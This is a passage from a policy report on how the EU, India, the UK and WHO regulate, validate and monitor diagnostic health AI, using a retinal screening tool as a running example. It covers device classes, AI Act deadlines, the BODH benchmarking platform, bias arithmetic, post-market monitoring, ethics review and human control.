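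Makers of most class I devices declare compliance themselves. From class IIa upwards, the company needs a certificate from a notified body, a firm that a national authority has designated to assess devices. About fifty hold this status under the regulation. The company chooses one, pays it, and submits a file describing the software, its intended purpose, known risks, clinical evidence, instructions for users and the plan for monitoring it after sale. The notified body reviews the file and audits the company's quality management system, meaning its procedures for design, testing and complaints. If satisfied, it issues a certificate for up to five years, and the company can put the CE mark on the product and sell it throughout the EU.

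Before a tool like this one is used on patients, a notified body, which is a firm paid by the manufacturer, examines it, but no government official has to. Authorities try to limit this conflict of interest by supervising notified bodies and inspecting them jointly with experts from other countries.

A CE mark doesn't always mean that an independent body has assessed the software. Before the EU's Medical Device Regulation replaced the older directives in 2021, companies could often place software in class I and certify it themselves. Transitional rules let some of these products stay on sale until the end of 2028 if their makers applied for a new certificate in time and have not significantly changed the design. A ministry in any country should therefore ask for the certificate itself and check which law, class and software version it covers.

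### How a device becomes a high-risk system

Diagnostic software as such is not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, so the retinal tool can be high-risk only as a regulated product. An AI system falls into that group if it meets both of these conditions:

- it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU laws listed in the Act's first annex, such as the Medical Device Regulation;
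- that law requires an outside body to assess the product.

The retinal tool meets both conditions, because it is a medical device in its own right and its class requires a notified body. The Act relies on device law to judge how dangerous a medical tool is, so class I software normally stays outside the high-risk category however sophisticated its AI, unless its use is on the list.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect in July 2026 and narrowed the definition of a safety component. AI that only assists the user or makes a product more convenient no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A feature that helps the nurse centre the eye in the camera's frame would be a borderline case, since a badly framed photograph can hide disease.

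High-risk status adds requirements on risk management, training data, documentation, automatic logs, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The notified body checks these within the device procedure, so the company does not need a second approval, and the company can add them to its existing quality system. Notified bodies for devices may do this under their present status if the authorities have already checked some of their competences, but they have to apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

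A ministry can also become a provider. Under Article 25 of the Act, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or sells or issues it under its own name, takes over the provider's duties. Retraining the retinal tool on the ministry's own photographs could count as a substantial modification. The omnibus makes these duties easier to meet, because the original company must now give the new provider the technical documentation, the known limitations and the access it needs for testing.

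### The dates after the digital omnibus

The AI Act of 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start of the duties for the listed uses and 2 August 2027 for regulated products. The omnibus came into force six days before the first of these deadlines and replaced both:

| Date | Which high-risk systems |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Systems on the Act's list of uses, such as software that decides who qualifies for health services |
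| 2 August 2028 | Systems that are high-risk because they are regulated products, including medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Systems for public authorities that were on the market before the dates above, even if their design has not changed |

A company that has sold even one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk duties until it significantly changes the design. The maker of the retinal tool could therefore supply it to private eye clinics in 2029 under device law alone. Health ministries get more protection, because systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design has not changed. A developer that improves its software every year will lose the exemption quickly, but the rule also gives companies a reason to keep selling old models.

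The delay covers deployers too. The fundamental rights assessment under Article 27 will apply only from December 2027, and until August 2028 no authority can fine a company for breaching the high-risk duties with a medical device. A ministry in the EU that buys the retinal tool today mainly has to respect the Act's bans and help its staff understand AI. The omnibus also softened this second duty from requiring a sufficient level of AI literacy to requiring measures that support it, so ministries and companies don't have to guarantee that any nurse reaches a particular level.

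Parliament and the member states gave two main reasons for the delay: national authorities were not in place and the technical standards were not ready. A company that follows an official "harmonised" standard can presume that it meets the matching legal requirement. Europe's standards bodies missed their deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one such standard, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline. The legal commentator Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that they only postpone the duties on high-risk systems, which remain as excessive as before. For patients, the delay means another year without specific rules on training data and human oversight, though device law protects them in the meantime.

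### The proposal to change how the Act applies to medical devices

The Medical Device Regulation is under revision. According to Amand-Eeckhout's (2026) briefing for the European Parliament, an evaluation found that the regulation had caused unnecessary costs, bottlenecks and delays in patients' access to devices. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), dated 16 December, would simplify the device rules and amend the first annex of the AI Act.

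That annex has two sections. Products covered by the laws in Section A, which now include medical devices, must meet the AI Act's requirements directly. For products in Section B, only a few of the Act's articles apply, and the product's own law is supposed to incorporate the requirements. The Commission wants to move medical devices to Section B, which the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) says would make the device rules the primary framework.

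Companies had hoped to get much of this through the omnibus. The industry's trade association, MedTech Europe, reports that Parliament supported moving the AI requirements fully into sector laws, but the member states insisted on parallel duties and prevailed. The industry did win a smaller concession, which requires the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 which AI Act duties it can limit because device law already protects people equally well.

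The omnibus did move machinery to Section B, which gives some idea of what could happen to medical devices. The Commission must write the Act's technical requirements and several provider duties into machinery law by August 2028, but its instructions do not mention Article 26, which sets out deployers' duties. If medical devices followed the same model, the company would face much the same demands under another law, but the Act might no longer require hospitals and ministries to assign competent people to oversee a tool or to monitor how it works. That would be a serious loss, because many failures depend on how a clinic uses a tool.

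The proposal would also rewrite Rule 11 and probably move some software to a lower class. Any tool that dropped into class I would no longer need a check by a notified body and, in most cases, would no longer count as high-risk. By early December 2026, Parliament's health committee had approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's text, according to *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, a report by RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a final law. Until they do, medical devices stay in Section A and the August 2028 date stands.

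### India's classes and licences

India's Medical Devices Rules of 2017 sort devices by risk into classes A (low), B (low to moderate), C (moderate to high) and D (high). Since April 2020 the government has treated all medical devices, including software with a medical purpose, as "drugs" under a 1940 law, and it phased in compulsory licences by October 2023. State authorities license Indian manufacturers of class A and B devices. The Central Drugs Standard Control Organisation (CDSCO), the national regulator, licenses Indian manufacturers of class C and D devices and all imports that need a licence. Unlike in the EU, a public official makes the final decision.

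CDSCO published a list of software types and their classes in 2021 and issued draft guidance on medical device software in October 2025. The draft distinguishes software that is itself a device from software that runs inside one, and it explains what companies need to file. The retinal tool would probably be in class B or C. An Indian manufacturer would apply to the state for class B and to CDSCO for class C, but the company in the example is importing its tool, so it would apply to CDSCO either way.

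SAHI's Recommendation 1 lists factors for classifying tools by risk, but it does not define tiers or explain how they would relate to classes A to D. New tiers would add little for the retinal tool, which the device rules already cover, but would be more useful for software that has no device class, such as a program that decides which villages a mobile clinic visits. A state could start with such software and put any unlicensed tool that affects access to care in its top tier.

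### The UK's acceptance of European approvals

The UK left the EU before the Medical Device Regulation applied, so Great Britain still uses rules from 2002 based on older EU directives, while Northern Ireland follows EU device law. The British classes have the same names as the European ones, but the 2002 rules place much diagnostic software in class I, where companies certify their own products. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) recognises this as a weakness and plans to move such software into higher classes.

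Until June 2030, the MHRA accepts CE-marked devices that comply with the current EU regulation, and it has proposed removing that end date. The company can therefore sell the retinal tool in Britain on its European certificate once it has appointed a UK representative and registered the tool with the MHRA. British patients benefit from the notified body's work without the MHRA repeating it.

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. The MHRA is adapting device rules instead, and since 2024 it has run the AI Airlock, where a few companies work with the regulator on difficult problems, such as how to approve software that keeps changing. In September 2025 the MHRA set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in health care, chaired by Alastair Denniston, an eye doctor who studies medical AI.

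The table follows the company's existing retinal tool through the three systems.

| | EU | India | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely class | IIb | B or C | I or IIa under British rules; IIb on its European certificate |
| What the company files | Technical file, clinical evaluation, risk analysis, quality system records, monitoring plan | Import application with device and factory files, quality certificate, proof of sale abroad and an Indian agent's details | Registration with the European certificate and a UK representative's details |
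| Who decides | A notified body | CDSCO | A notified body in the EU; the MHRA registers the tool |
| What the ministry may not do first | Use the tool in routine care without a CE mark | Bring in or distribute the tool without a licence | Use the tool in routine care without a valid mark |

All three systems allow studies of an unapproved device with permission from the regulator and an ethics committee. Without that permission, a pilot in which nurses send patients home because the tool found nothing is ordinary care with an unapproved device. An Indian state that wants to follow SAHI's advice on pilots therefore needs either a licensed tool or permission for a study.

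### WHO's advice and reliance on foreign approvals

Many countries could not run any of these systems alone. WHO has long estimated that only about three in ten national regulators can carry out their core work, and its experts warned in 2021 that many lack the capacity to assess AI. The experts accepted lighter checks for low-risk tools, which would let a small agency spend its time on diagnostic software rather than appointment reminders.

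WHO's 2023 supplement, *Regulatory considerations on artificial intelligence for health*, lists subjects for regulators to cover: documentation, risk management throughout a product's life, intended use and validation, data quality, privacy, and cooperation between regulators, companies, clinicians and patients. It creates no risk classes or licences of its own. It would give regulators good questions to ask companies, but they also need someone who can judge the answers.

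The usual solution is reliance, in which a regulator gives significant weight to another authority's assessment but remains responsible for its own decision. WHO distinguishes this from recognition, in which a country accepts the foreign decision as its own. Britain's treatment of CE marks is close to recognition. Indian law also takes foreign approvals into account. CDSCO can license an imported device without a clinical study in India if the device is on free sale in the EU, the UK, the US, Canada, Australia or Japan.

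Reliance saves time and avoids duplicate work, and for a syringe it rarely does harm. It is riskier for software trained on data from patients in one place. Suppose the retinal tool correctly refers 90 of every 100 patients who need treatment and wrongly refers 10 of every 100 who do not. In a city hospital where 300 of 1,000 patients need treatment, it makes 270 correct referrals and 70 wrong ones. In the rural district, 500 of the 8,000 people with diabetes need treatment, so the tool makes 450 correct referrals and 750 wrong ones. Most of the people who travel to the district hospital would not need to go, even though the tool is as accurate as its certificate suggests.

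The tool's accuracy could also fall in practice, because the clinics use cheaper cameras, the nurses have less experience, or the patients have other eye diseases that were rare in the training photographs. The notified body assessed the tool for the use the company declared, which may have been in a hospital with trained photographers. If the company corrects a fault in Europe, the ministry's regulator may not hear about it unless the contract or local law requires the company to report it.

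India's regulator, CDSCO, can waive the clinical study for a device with no licensed equivalent in the country only if, among other conditions, nothing suggests that the device would perform differently in Indian patients and the company promises a study after launch. The condition about Indian patients is sensible, but it is weak when nobody has looked for a difference, because the lack of evidence then counts in the company's favour.

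A small regulator can get more from reliance by dividing the work. It can accept the notified body's judgement on the quality of the company's procedures and the security of its software, which vary little from one country to the next. Its few staff can then check whether the declared use covers local conditions, such as a nurse in a rural clinic and the camera she will have. The regulator can license the tool for a limited number of clinics until it has results from them.

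## Testing a tool and monitoring it in use

A regulator that licenses the retinal tool for a few clinics until it has local results needs to know which results would count. The first two are usually sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the tool refers, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the tool does not refer. The tool in the district example scored 90 per cent on both. These figures measure how well the software sorts photographs, but whether patients keep their sight also depends on the nurse, the camera, the journey and the surgeon. The frameworks differ on how much of this somebody has to test. Validation, the frameworks' term for this testing, means checking that a tool performs as intended on the people and in the places where it will be used.

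### The evidence each framework asks for

WHO's experts took the strictest position in 2021. They wanted a system's superior accuracy to be proven in prospective randomised trials, in which researchers recruit patients, randomly assign who gets the AI, and follow both groups. The ITU edition of their guidance expressly rejects performance "against existing datasets in a laboratory" as a substitute.

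The experts ranked evidence from trials above explanations of how the software works. Doctors have often used treatments before anyone understood how they worked, and a regulator can likewise find out whether a model helps without knowing how it works. Explanations can mislead, because a model learns associations that may not be causes, and a doctor who finds an explanation convincing may use the tool for something nobody has tested. Trials can also reveal hazards that nobody predicted, especially if they recruit a varied population.

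WHO softened this position in its 2023 supplement on regulation. It calls randomised trials the gold standard, especially for the highest-risk tools, but accepts prospective testing of other tools in real use if there is a suitable comparison. An ITU technical report on clinical evaluation (2023) sets a similar standard: "a clinical study with a relevant comparator and a meaningful endpoint". For the retinal tool, the relevant comparator is whoever would otherwise read the photographs, and a meaningful endpoint would be treatment received or sight saved. Agreement with an expert's reading is a weaker endpoint.

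EU law requires less than either. Under the Medical Device Regulation, the company writes a clinical evaluation, which can combine its own studies, published research and data on equivalent devices. The law generally requires a new clinical study only for class III devices and implants, so a company can get class IIb software certified by testing it on stored photographs. From August 2028 the AI Act will also require the company to test the tool against measures and thresholds it set beforehand, and to state the tool's accuracy in the instructions. Neither law requires a randomised trial or a comparison with trained graders.

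In SAHI, India's Ministry of Health and Family Welfare asks for "more rigorous and prospective validation" of higher-risk tools and allows lighter validation for lower-risk ones. Evaluators should compare a tool with a reference standard or current best practice, report its sensitivity and specificity, look for differences between groups of patients, and consider before launch how its performance might decline. The ministry leaves the thresholds to frameworks to be developed under Recommendation 26. It also says that "traditional clinical trials may not always be appropriate" because AI systems keep changing, and Recommendation 28 calls for trial designs that suit them.

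A company may replace the tested version of its software before a long trial ends, but a trial of a screening programme tests much more than the software. A new version that reads photographs slightly better does not change whether a farmer can afford the bus to the district hospital, so results about referrals and treatment stay useful after the update. Researchers can also agree in advance which updates they will allow during the trial.

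### How BODH works

BODH, the Benchmarking Open Data Platform for Health AI, is India's main practical effort to produce evidence on whether health AI tools work. The National Health Authority and IIT Kanpur, an engineering university, signed the agreement behind it in October 2024, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Transforming Healthcare Delivery Through Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A fair test needs records from many Indian hospitals, but hospitals should not give patients' records to companies, and companies do not want to hand over their software. IIT Kanpur's *UP Digital Health Stack* describes BODH's aim as testing private models on private data while each side learns almost nothing about the other's model or data.

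The method is federated evaluation. MLCommons, an industry group that runs a similar platform for medical AI, explains it as passing a fully trained model from site to site and then combining the results. Applied to the retinal tool, BODH would work roughly like this:

1. Hospitals and laboratories join the platform and keep their own records. They prepare test sets of anonymised photographs, each with a diagnosis that experts have made. IndiaMedToday's *Union Health Minister launches SAHI and BODH to anchor safe AI use* (2026) reports that they will receive incentives for taking part.
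2. The company submits its software to the platform without seeing any photographs.
3. The software reads the photographs where they are stored, and the platform compares its answers with the experts' diagnoses.
4. The company gets back scores. If it used the platform for training, it gets back new model weights, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts.
5. The platform publishes the scores as a benchmark, so that a ministry can compare several tools on the same photographs.

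BODH AI may hold some of its data centrally. Millennium Post's *Health Minister JP Nadda launches BODH AI at India AI Impact Summit* mentions central private test sets, while officials quoted in Rediff's *How India Is Leading The Way In Health AI Benchmarking* (2026) say that data remain at the source and move only with the patient's consent. The platform could use a small central set to compare products and larger sets kept in hospitals.

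Either way, the test photographs have to stay secret. Even then, a company could submit 20 versions of its tool, all with a true sensitivity of 90 per cent. If the test set contains 200 people with the disease, the best of the 20 will probably score about 94 per cent by luck alone, and the company can advertise that one. Ang's *India to harness ABDM data to develop public AI* reports that the original plan included a database that protects against this practice, known as statistical dredging. A simpler protection is to limit the number of attempts and publish them all.

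The platform's first public trial was a competition at IIT Kanpur in January 2026, a month before the official launch. It attracted 374 registrations from individuals and teams. Participants built models for three tasks: estimating a child's bone age, detecting cataract and detecting diabetic eye disease. The organisers scored the models on "Golden Datasets" and gave prizes for the most accurate. IIT Kanpur (2026) called the event a pilot and said that the platform was already running at the National Health Authority and that ICMR was trying it out. The university's account does not give the scores, the size of the test sets or any results for separate groups of patients.

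In May 2026, officials were still describing a platform under development, Rediff reported. They also linked it to insurance, where AI could help process the nearly 40,000 claims that India's public health insurance scheme receives each day. A second competition, with more than 3,500 participants, covered sorting medical documents, checking X-rays against claims and spotting forged records. These are sensible uses, but a state health department that wants to buy a retinal tool needs published scores for products on the market, which competition entries do not provide.

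### What a benchmark can replace

Millennium Post reports that Nisheeth Srivastava, who leads the project at IIT Kanpur, expects BODH to replace randomised trials as the default way for outsiders to audit health AI, in India and globally. WHO's experts rejected that substitution in 2021. SAHI expresses doubts about traditional trials but does not call for replacing them.

The case for benchmarks is better than WHO's wording suggests. A benchmark can test ten products in a week and be rerun after every update, while a trial of one product takes years. Sunil Kumar Barnwal, head of the National Health Authority, argues that systems trained on foreign data may fail in India because diseases, patients and medical practice differ. A benchmark using Indian photographs would catch many of these failures before they harm patients.

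In the UK, researchers led by Alicja Rudnicka of City St George's, University of London, with partners including Moorfields Eye Hospital, ran a large-scale test of several companies' AI systems for diabetic eye disease, using photographs from the national screening service. The Ophthalmologist's *World-first platform sets new standard for fair and transparent AI evaluation* reports that the systems were more than 96 per cent accurate for moderate to severe disease and more than 95 per cent for the most advanced form, and did equally well across ethnic groups. Each took between a quarter of a second and 45 seconds per patient, compared with up to 20 minutes for a human grader. In Moorfields Eye Hospital's *World-first platform for transparent, fair and equitable use of AI in healthcare*, Rudnicka concludes that the systems are safe for the National Health Service.

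That conclusion is reasonable in Britain, where the screening service already has trained photographers, a system for inviting patients, and hospitals to treat those it refers. A rural district may have none of these, so its ministry could conclude much less from the same scores. A test set also includes only photographs that somebody managed to take and store. Benchmarking competitions typically use small, curated sets from a few centres, according to the abstract of *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI*, a study of a competition on brain tumour scans. BODH could do better by drawing on many hospitals, but a clinic that still keeps paper records has nothing to contribute, and its patients are often the ones the ministry most wants to reach.

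BODH could therefore replace and improve on the laboratory part of a company's evidence, because the company would no longer choose its own test photographs. A ministry can use the scores to choose between tools and reject poor ones. It would still need to find out in its clinics how many of the nurse's photographs are too blurred to read, whether she trusts the result, and how many patients travel after a referral, because BODH cannot measure these.

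### Bias in two groups of patients

A tool can do well on average but badly for some patients. Suppose the retinal tool has a sensitivity of 92 per cent in group A, which supplied most of the training photographs, and 80 per cent in group B. Group B might be older people whose cataracts cloud the picture, people with darker retinas, or everyone photographed with a cheaper camera. As in the earlier district, 625 of every 10,000 people screened need treatment.

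| Per 10,000 people screened | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who need treatment | 625 | 625 |
| Sensitivity | 92% | 80% |
| Correctly referred | 575 | 500 |
| Missed and told to come back next year | 50 | 125 |

The tool misses people with the disease two and a half times as often in group B as in group A. If the company's test included 500 people with the disease from group A and 100 from group B, the tool would have found 460 and 80 of them, which is 540 of the 600, or 90 per cent. A ministry that saw only the overall figure would not know that the tool works less well for group B.

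A tool with equal sensitivity in both groups can still harm one more than the other. If diabetes has gone untreated for longer in group B and 1,000 of every 10,000 people there need treatment, a tool with 90 per cent sensitivity in both groups would miss about 63 people in group A and 100 in group B. The company could lower the tool's threshold for referral in group B, which would catch more cases but would also send more healthy people to the district hospital.

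A test also needs enough people with the disease in each subgroup. If it includes 20 people with the disease from group B and the tool finds 16, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 58 to 92 per cent, so the company can truthfully report that it found no significant difference from group A. If the test includes 100 such people and the tool finds 80, the range narrows to between 71 and 87 per cent. Finding 100 people with the disease means screening about 1,600 from group B. A ministry should therefore ask for the number of people with the disease in each group as well as the percentages.

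All the frameworks want representative data, but they define it differently:

- WHO's 2023 supplement on regulation asks developers to describe the people in their training data and to test on independent data that represent the intended patients and setting.
- Under the AI Act, data for training and testing a high-risk system must be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the intended purpose, and must take account of the place where people will use the system. The instructions have to give performance for particular groups "when appropriate".
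- ICMR's guidelines want training data that are accurate and represent the population in which the tool will be used.
- SAHI's Recommendation 4 covers both the population and the setting, and Recommendation 10 warns against data from a few well-equipped hospitals. Its text on evaluation asks for subgroup analysis.

SAHI's wording is the most useful for the rural clinics, because "setting" covers the camera and the nurse as well as the patients. The European rule is the only one of the four enforced by a fine, but it requires testing only for the purpose the company declares. If that purpose is screening in European hospitals, photographs from European hospitals are enough. PAHO's AI-GUARD stops a project that has no results for different groups, so it protects a buyer outside the EU better than the Act does.

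Checking for bias requires knowing who belongs to which group, which can be sensitive or illegal to record. Shaw and colleagues describe a project in South Africa, Nigeria, Tanzania, Uganda and the US that planned to collect data on tribe, clan or religion to keep its algorithm from being biased against any community. Some members of those communities might want to appear in the data and others might not. In Rwanda, recording tribal identity is against the law. The AI Act lets companies use sensitive data such as ethnicity to find and correct bias, under strict conditions. BODH's anonymised records pose a milder version of this problem, because anonymising can remove details that an evaluator needs. Age band, sex, district and camera model are a workable minimum, and they rarely identify anybody.

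### Retinal screening in real clinics

Experience in Thailand shows how much a tool's results on a benchmark can differ from its results in a clinic. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2019) tested Google's software for diabetic eye disease on stored photographs from the Thai national screening programme. The software found about 97 per cent of the cases that needed referral, compared with 74 per cent for the programme's own graders, though its specificity was slightly lower.

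Use in clinics revealed problems that no test on stored photographs could have found. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020), Beede and colleagues at Google observed and interviewed staff at 11 Thai clinics where nurses used the system. In the first six months, it rejected 21 per cent of 1,838 photographs as not good enough to read, often because the rooms were too bright. Under the study's rules, patients with rejected photographs had to see a specialist elsewhere, even when the nurse could see that the eye looked healthy. Some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study because they feared sending them on needless journeys. Slow connections also delayed uploads.

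The clinics adapted, and later results were better. In a prospective study, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics. The software detected 91 per cent of sight-threatening cases, against 85 per cent for retina specialists reading the same photographs, and both had a specificity of about 95 per cent. Nobody was assigned to ordinary care, so the study measured accuracy under real conditions but not whether more patients got treatment.

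India has the largest body of evidence from routine use. By 2023 the Aravind hospitals in southern India had screened hundreds of thousands of people with Google's software. Brant and colleagues (2025) drew a random sample of about 1 per cent, 4,537 patients from 45 sites, and had American eye doctors grade the photographs again. The software had caught 97 per cent of severe cases, with a specificity of 96 per cent. About one photograph in eight was unreadable. The study is strong evidence that accuracy held up over four years, but it covers only one hospital group, which is famous for efficient eye care and has its own network of rural centres.

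India's public programme has published much less. According to the Press Information Bureau, MadhuNetrAI had benefited 7,100 patients at 38 facilities by February 2026. That figure counts the people the programme reached, but does not show how many cases the tool missed, how many patients it referred unnecessarily, or how many of those referred saw a doctor.

Some randomised trials of retinal AI have taken place in poorer countries. In Rwanda, Mathenge and colleagues (2022) randomised 275 patients who needed a referral. Half got their result from the AI at once, while the others waited three to five days for a human grader. In the first group 51.5 per cent went to their eye appointment, compared with 39.6 per cent in the second. The software helped these patients through its speed, which is only a convenience in a benchmark. Even so, nearly half of those who got an instant result did not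 go. In Bangladesh, Abràmoff and colleagues (2023) randomly chose the days on which a diabetes clinic would use AI screening, and its specialists saw about 40 per cent more patients per hour on those days. The lead author founded the company that makes the software, but the team had published its plan in advance.

None of these trials measured patients' sight. A trial that did so for diabetic eye disease would take years and many thousands of patients, and ministries won't wait for that. But large trials of AI screening are possible. In Sweden's MASAI trial, more than 100,000 women had their breast X-rays read either by two radiologists or with AI support. The researchers counted the cancers that appeared between screening rounds, which are mostly ones that screening missed, and found no more of them in the AI group. Recruitment began in 2021 and this result came out in 2026.

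A cheaper option is for ministries to draw lots to decide which clinics get the tool first, since few can equip every clinic at once. If a ministry has 60 clinics and money for 20 a year, the 40 that would have had to wait anyway provide the comparison. The ministry counts how many people with diabetes in each clinic's area receive eye treatment within three months of a diagnosis. This is a randomised trial that fits SAHI's call for designs suited to changing software, and it costs little more than the records the ministry ought to keep.

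### The tuberculosis figure

The Indian government's best-known result for health AI is a 12 to 16 per cent gain in case detection from Cough Against TB, a tool that analyses the sound of a person's cough. The argument for moving quickly where treatment is available rests partly on this figure, but neither SAHI nor the Press Information Bureau, which repeats it, gives a study, a comparison group or the number of cases found.

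It could mean that health workers asked people the usual symptom questions, then used the tool, and found 12 to 16 further patients for every 100 that the questions alone had identified. That would be a benefit of the software. It could also mean that districts with the tool reported more cases than before, in which case extra staff, publicity or a screening campaign might explain some or all of the rise. India, for example, ran an intensive 100-day campaign against tuberculosis from December 2024. Or the tool may have sent more people for laboratory tests, which then found more cases. Testing the same number of people chosen at random would also have found some, so the number of tests per extra case matters too.

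Independent evidence that cough sounds can identify tuberculosis is modest. Jaganath and colleagues (2024) ran an open competition with recordings from more than 2,000 adults in seven countries, including India. Given one person with tuberculosis and one without, the best model based on sound alone picked out the right person about 74 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The best model that also used information such as age, weight and symptoms reached 83 per cent. All the participants already had a cough that worried a doctor, so the results may not apply to screening whole villages.

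The gain that SAHI reports is plausible for a tool of this kind, used alongside questions about symptoms. The 27 per cent fall in bad outcomes that the Press Information Bureau reports for another AI tool is harder to accept. That tool predicts which tuberculosis patients are likely to do badly, so that staff can look after them more closely. The fall came after the programme introduced the tool nationwide, so there are no districts without it for comparison. Other improvements to treatment in those years could have caused part of the fall. The ministry could settle doubts about both figures by publishing the methods and the underlying counts.

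### Monitoring after launch

A tool that passed its tests can later perform worse when clinics buy a new camera, the programme reaches older patients, or the company releases an update that improves results elsewhere but worsens them locally. SAHI's glossary calls this decline "model drift". In Recommendation 7, the ministry asks for monitoring after deployment to catch drift and bias, and says the findings should inform decisions about whether to update, re-test or withdraw a tool.

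Monitoring referral numbers can fail to reveal that a tool is missing more cases of disease. Suppose new cameras cut the retinal tool's sensitivity from 90 to 70 per cent while its specificity stays the same. For every 10,000 people screened, referrals fall from 1,500 to 1,375, which looks like ordinary variation, but missed cases rise from about 63 to about 188. The only way to find these cases is to recheck people the tool sent home. An expert who reads 500 of their photographs, chosen at random, should find about four missed cases when the tool works properly and about 11 after the decline. At 20 minutes each, this is roughly four weeks' work for one grader. The sample at the Aravind hospitals was a check of this kind, and a ministry could budget for one from the start. The share of unreadable photographs is easier to track and gives early warning of problems with cameras and training.

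The law relies mainly on reports to find problems with devices in use. In the EU, makers of medical devices must collect data on their products in use and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. Makers of class IIb devices must also update a safety report every year. India has a national programme for reporting harm from devices, and importers have reporting duties too. These systems work for a pacemaker that stops but work badly for a retinal tool, because a woman whose disease the tool missed may lose her sight two years later and see a doctor in another town who has never heard of it. From August 2028 the AI Act will also require makers of high-risk medical devices to follow a plan for monitoring performance throughout the product's life, which is closer to what tools like this need.

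Several parties can stop a tool that has gone wrong.

| | EU | India |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Must correct, withdraw or recall a device that breaks the rules | Must recall a device that is likely to be dangerous |
| Whoever approved the tool | The notified body can suspend or withdraw its certificate | CDSCO can suspend or cancel the licence |
| Public authorities | National authorities can restrict or ban the device | CDSCO and state regulators can stop its sale |
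| The health ministry using it | From August 2028, must suspend a high-risk system it has reason to think dangerous, and tell the company and the authorities | Can stop using it, but SAHI does not say who should decide |

The last row matters most in practice, because the ministry is likely to notice a problem first. As with a pilot, the ministry should decide beforehand who can order a suspension and how many missed cases would trigger it. The purchase contract also has to allow suspension, or the ministry may owe the licence fee for a tool it has switched off. The contract should require notice of every update and let the ministry keep the old version until the clinics have checked the new one.

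Monitoring also takes staff time. CNA's *As AI reaches rural India* (2026) reports that expanding AI there means fitting it into the routines of health workers who are already stretched. If a nurse has to fill in a form for every result, she will probably stop using either the form or the tool. The software should automatically record its version, the camera used and the result, so that the nurse adds only what she alone knows, such as whether the patient agreed to go.

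### Ethics review of trials

Most of the studies above needed approval from a research ethics committee. A committee reviewing a trial of the retinal tool would want to know what happens to patients in the comparison group, who rechecks the people sent home, and when the researchers would stop early. Since 2020, medical journals have had guidelines for reporting trials of AI, under which authors should name the software version and explain how they handled poor-quality input. A committee can ask for the same details before the trial begins.

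Many ethics committees find it hard to review AI tools. SAHI, published by India's Ministry of Health and Family Welfare, says that the country's institutional ethics committees often cannot assess where the data came from and whom they represent, whether the evaluation method is suitable, the risks of bias and drift, or what it means to test a system that keeps changing. Its Recommendation 23 would make the committees "AI-ready", under a framework that had not been written when SAHI came out. Shaw and colleagues cite similar gaps elsewhere. Committees in the United States are poorly prepared to review plans for sharing data in AI research, and committee members in South Africa vary in how well they understand the rules on large health datasets.

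WHO has now concluded that training alone won't fix the problem. Its *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (2026), announced in September, comes from the same expert group as the 2021 guidance, with the same chairs and lead writer. It finds that the way ethics committees operate is unfit for AI research for three reasons. They review studies too early, they work separately and may not coordinate when a study covers several countries, and private companies may never submit their research to them.

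Each of these could affect the retinal tool. A committee approves the plan before the software has read any local photographs, so the committee learns about blurred pictures only if it asks for a report after the first few hundred patients. If the company runs the trial in three countries, three committees may each assume that another has checked the training data. And if the company tests the tool on photographs it already owns, in a country whose rules cover only universities and hospitals, no committee may review the study. Shaw and colleagues warn of a related practice, "ethics dumping", in which researchers from rich countries take contentious studies to committees in poorer ones because approval is easier to get there.

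WHO's report therefore discusses what funders, journals, bodies that control access to data, regulators and health ministries could do, in addition to committees. Funders can refuse to pay for studies that have not had independent review, and journals can refuse to publish them. In India, BODH could play a similar part by accepting a company's software only if the company first registers its planned tests.

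Recommendation 23 would also have committees review the "research and deployment" of AI, and the review of deployment may matter more than the training. At present, the committees' role in India ends when the research does. If states extend it to deployment, a ministry that buys the retinal tool would have to show an ethics committee its evidence, its plan for rechecking patients and its rule for stopping. That would close a gap, since a national programme exposes far more people to the software than any trial. But most committee members are busy clinicians and academics, and India has hundreds of districts. Sending every purchase to them would cause either long delays or cursory approvals. A state could limit the review to tools that influence diagnosis or treatment, and have one well-staffed committee do it for all its districts.

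## Human control of medical decisions and the right to an explanation

A licence and good test results leave open who decides about an individual patient. In the rural clinics, the retinal tool shows "come back next year", the nurse passes the message on, and the patient goes home. All the frameworks call for human control over such decisions, but they differ on how much a person has to do for that control to count.

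### Three ideas of control

WHO's experts asked for the most human control, writing in their 2021 guidance that people should remain in full control of health systems and medical decisions. They wanted clinicians to be able to choose whether to use AI for a particular decision and to override it. They also suggested that designers have systems rank several options, because a doctor who sees three possible diagnoses still has to choose. Oversight could vary with the risk as long as it stayed "meaningful".

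The experts also wanted patients to have control. They wanted informed consent to cover the use of AI in diagnosis and treatment, and they did not want anyone to lose essential services for refusing it. SAHI's sutras, unlike ICMR's guidelines, give patients no such right. In a district with no eye doctor, the right is of little use unless someone else can read the photograph. If one in twenty of the 8,000 people with diabetes refused AI, the city hospital would have 400 photographs a year to read, well within the 3,000 it has offered to take.

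The EU's expert group had distinguished three arrangements in 2019:

- human-in-the-loop, where a person can intervene in every decision the system makes;
- human-on-the-loop, where people can intervene during the design and then monitor the system as it runs;
- human-in-command, where people oversee the system's whole activity, including its social and legal effects, and decide when and how to use it, or whether to use it at all.

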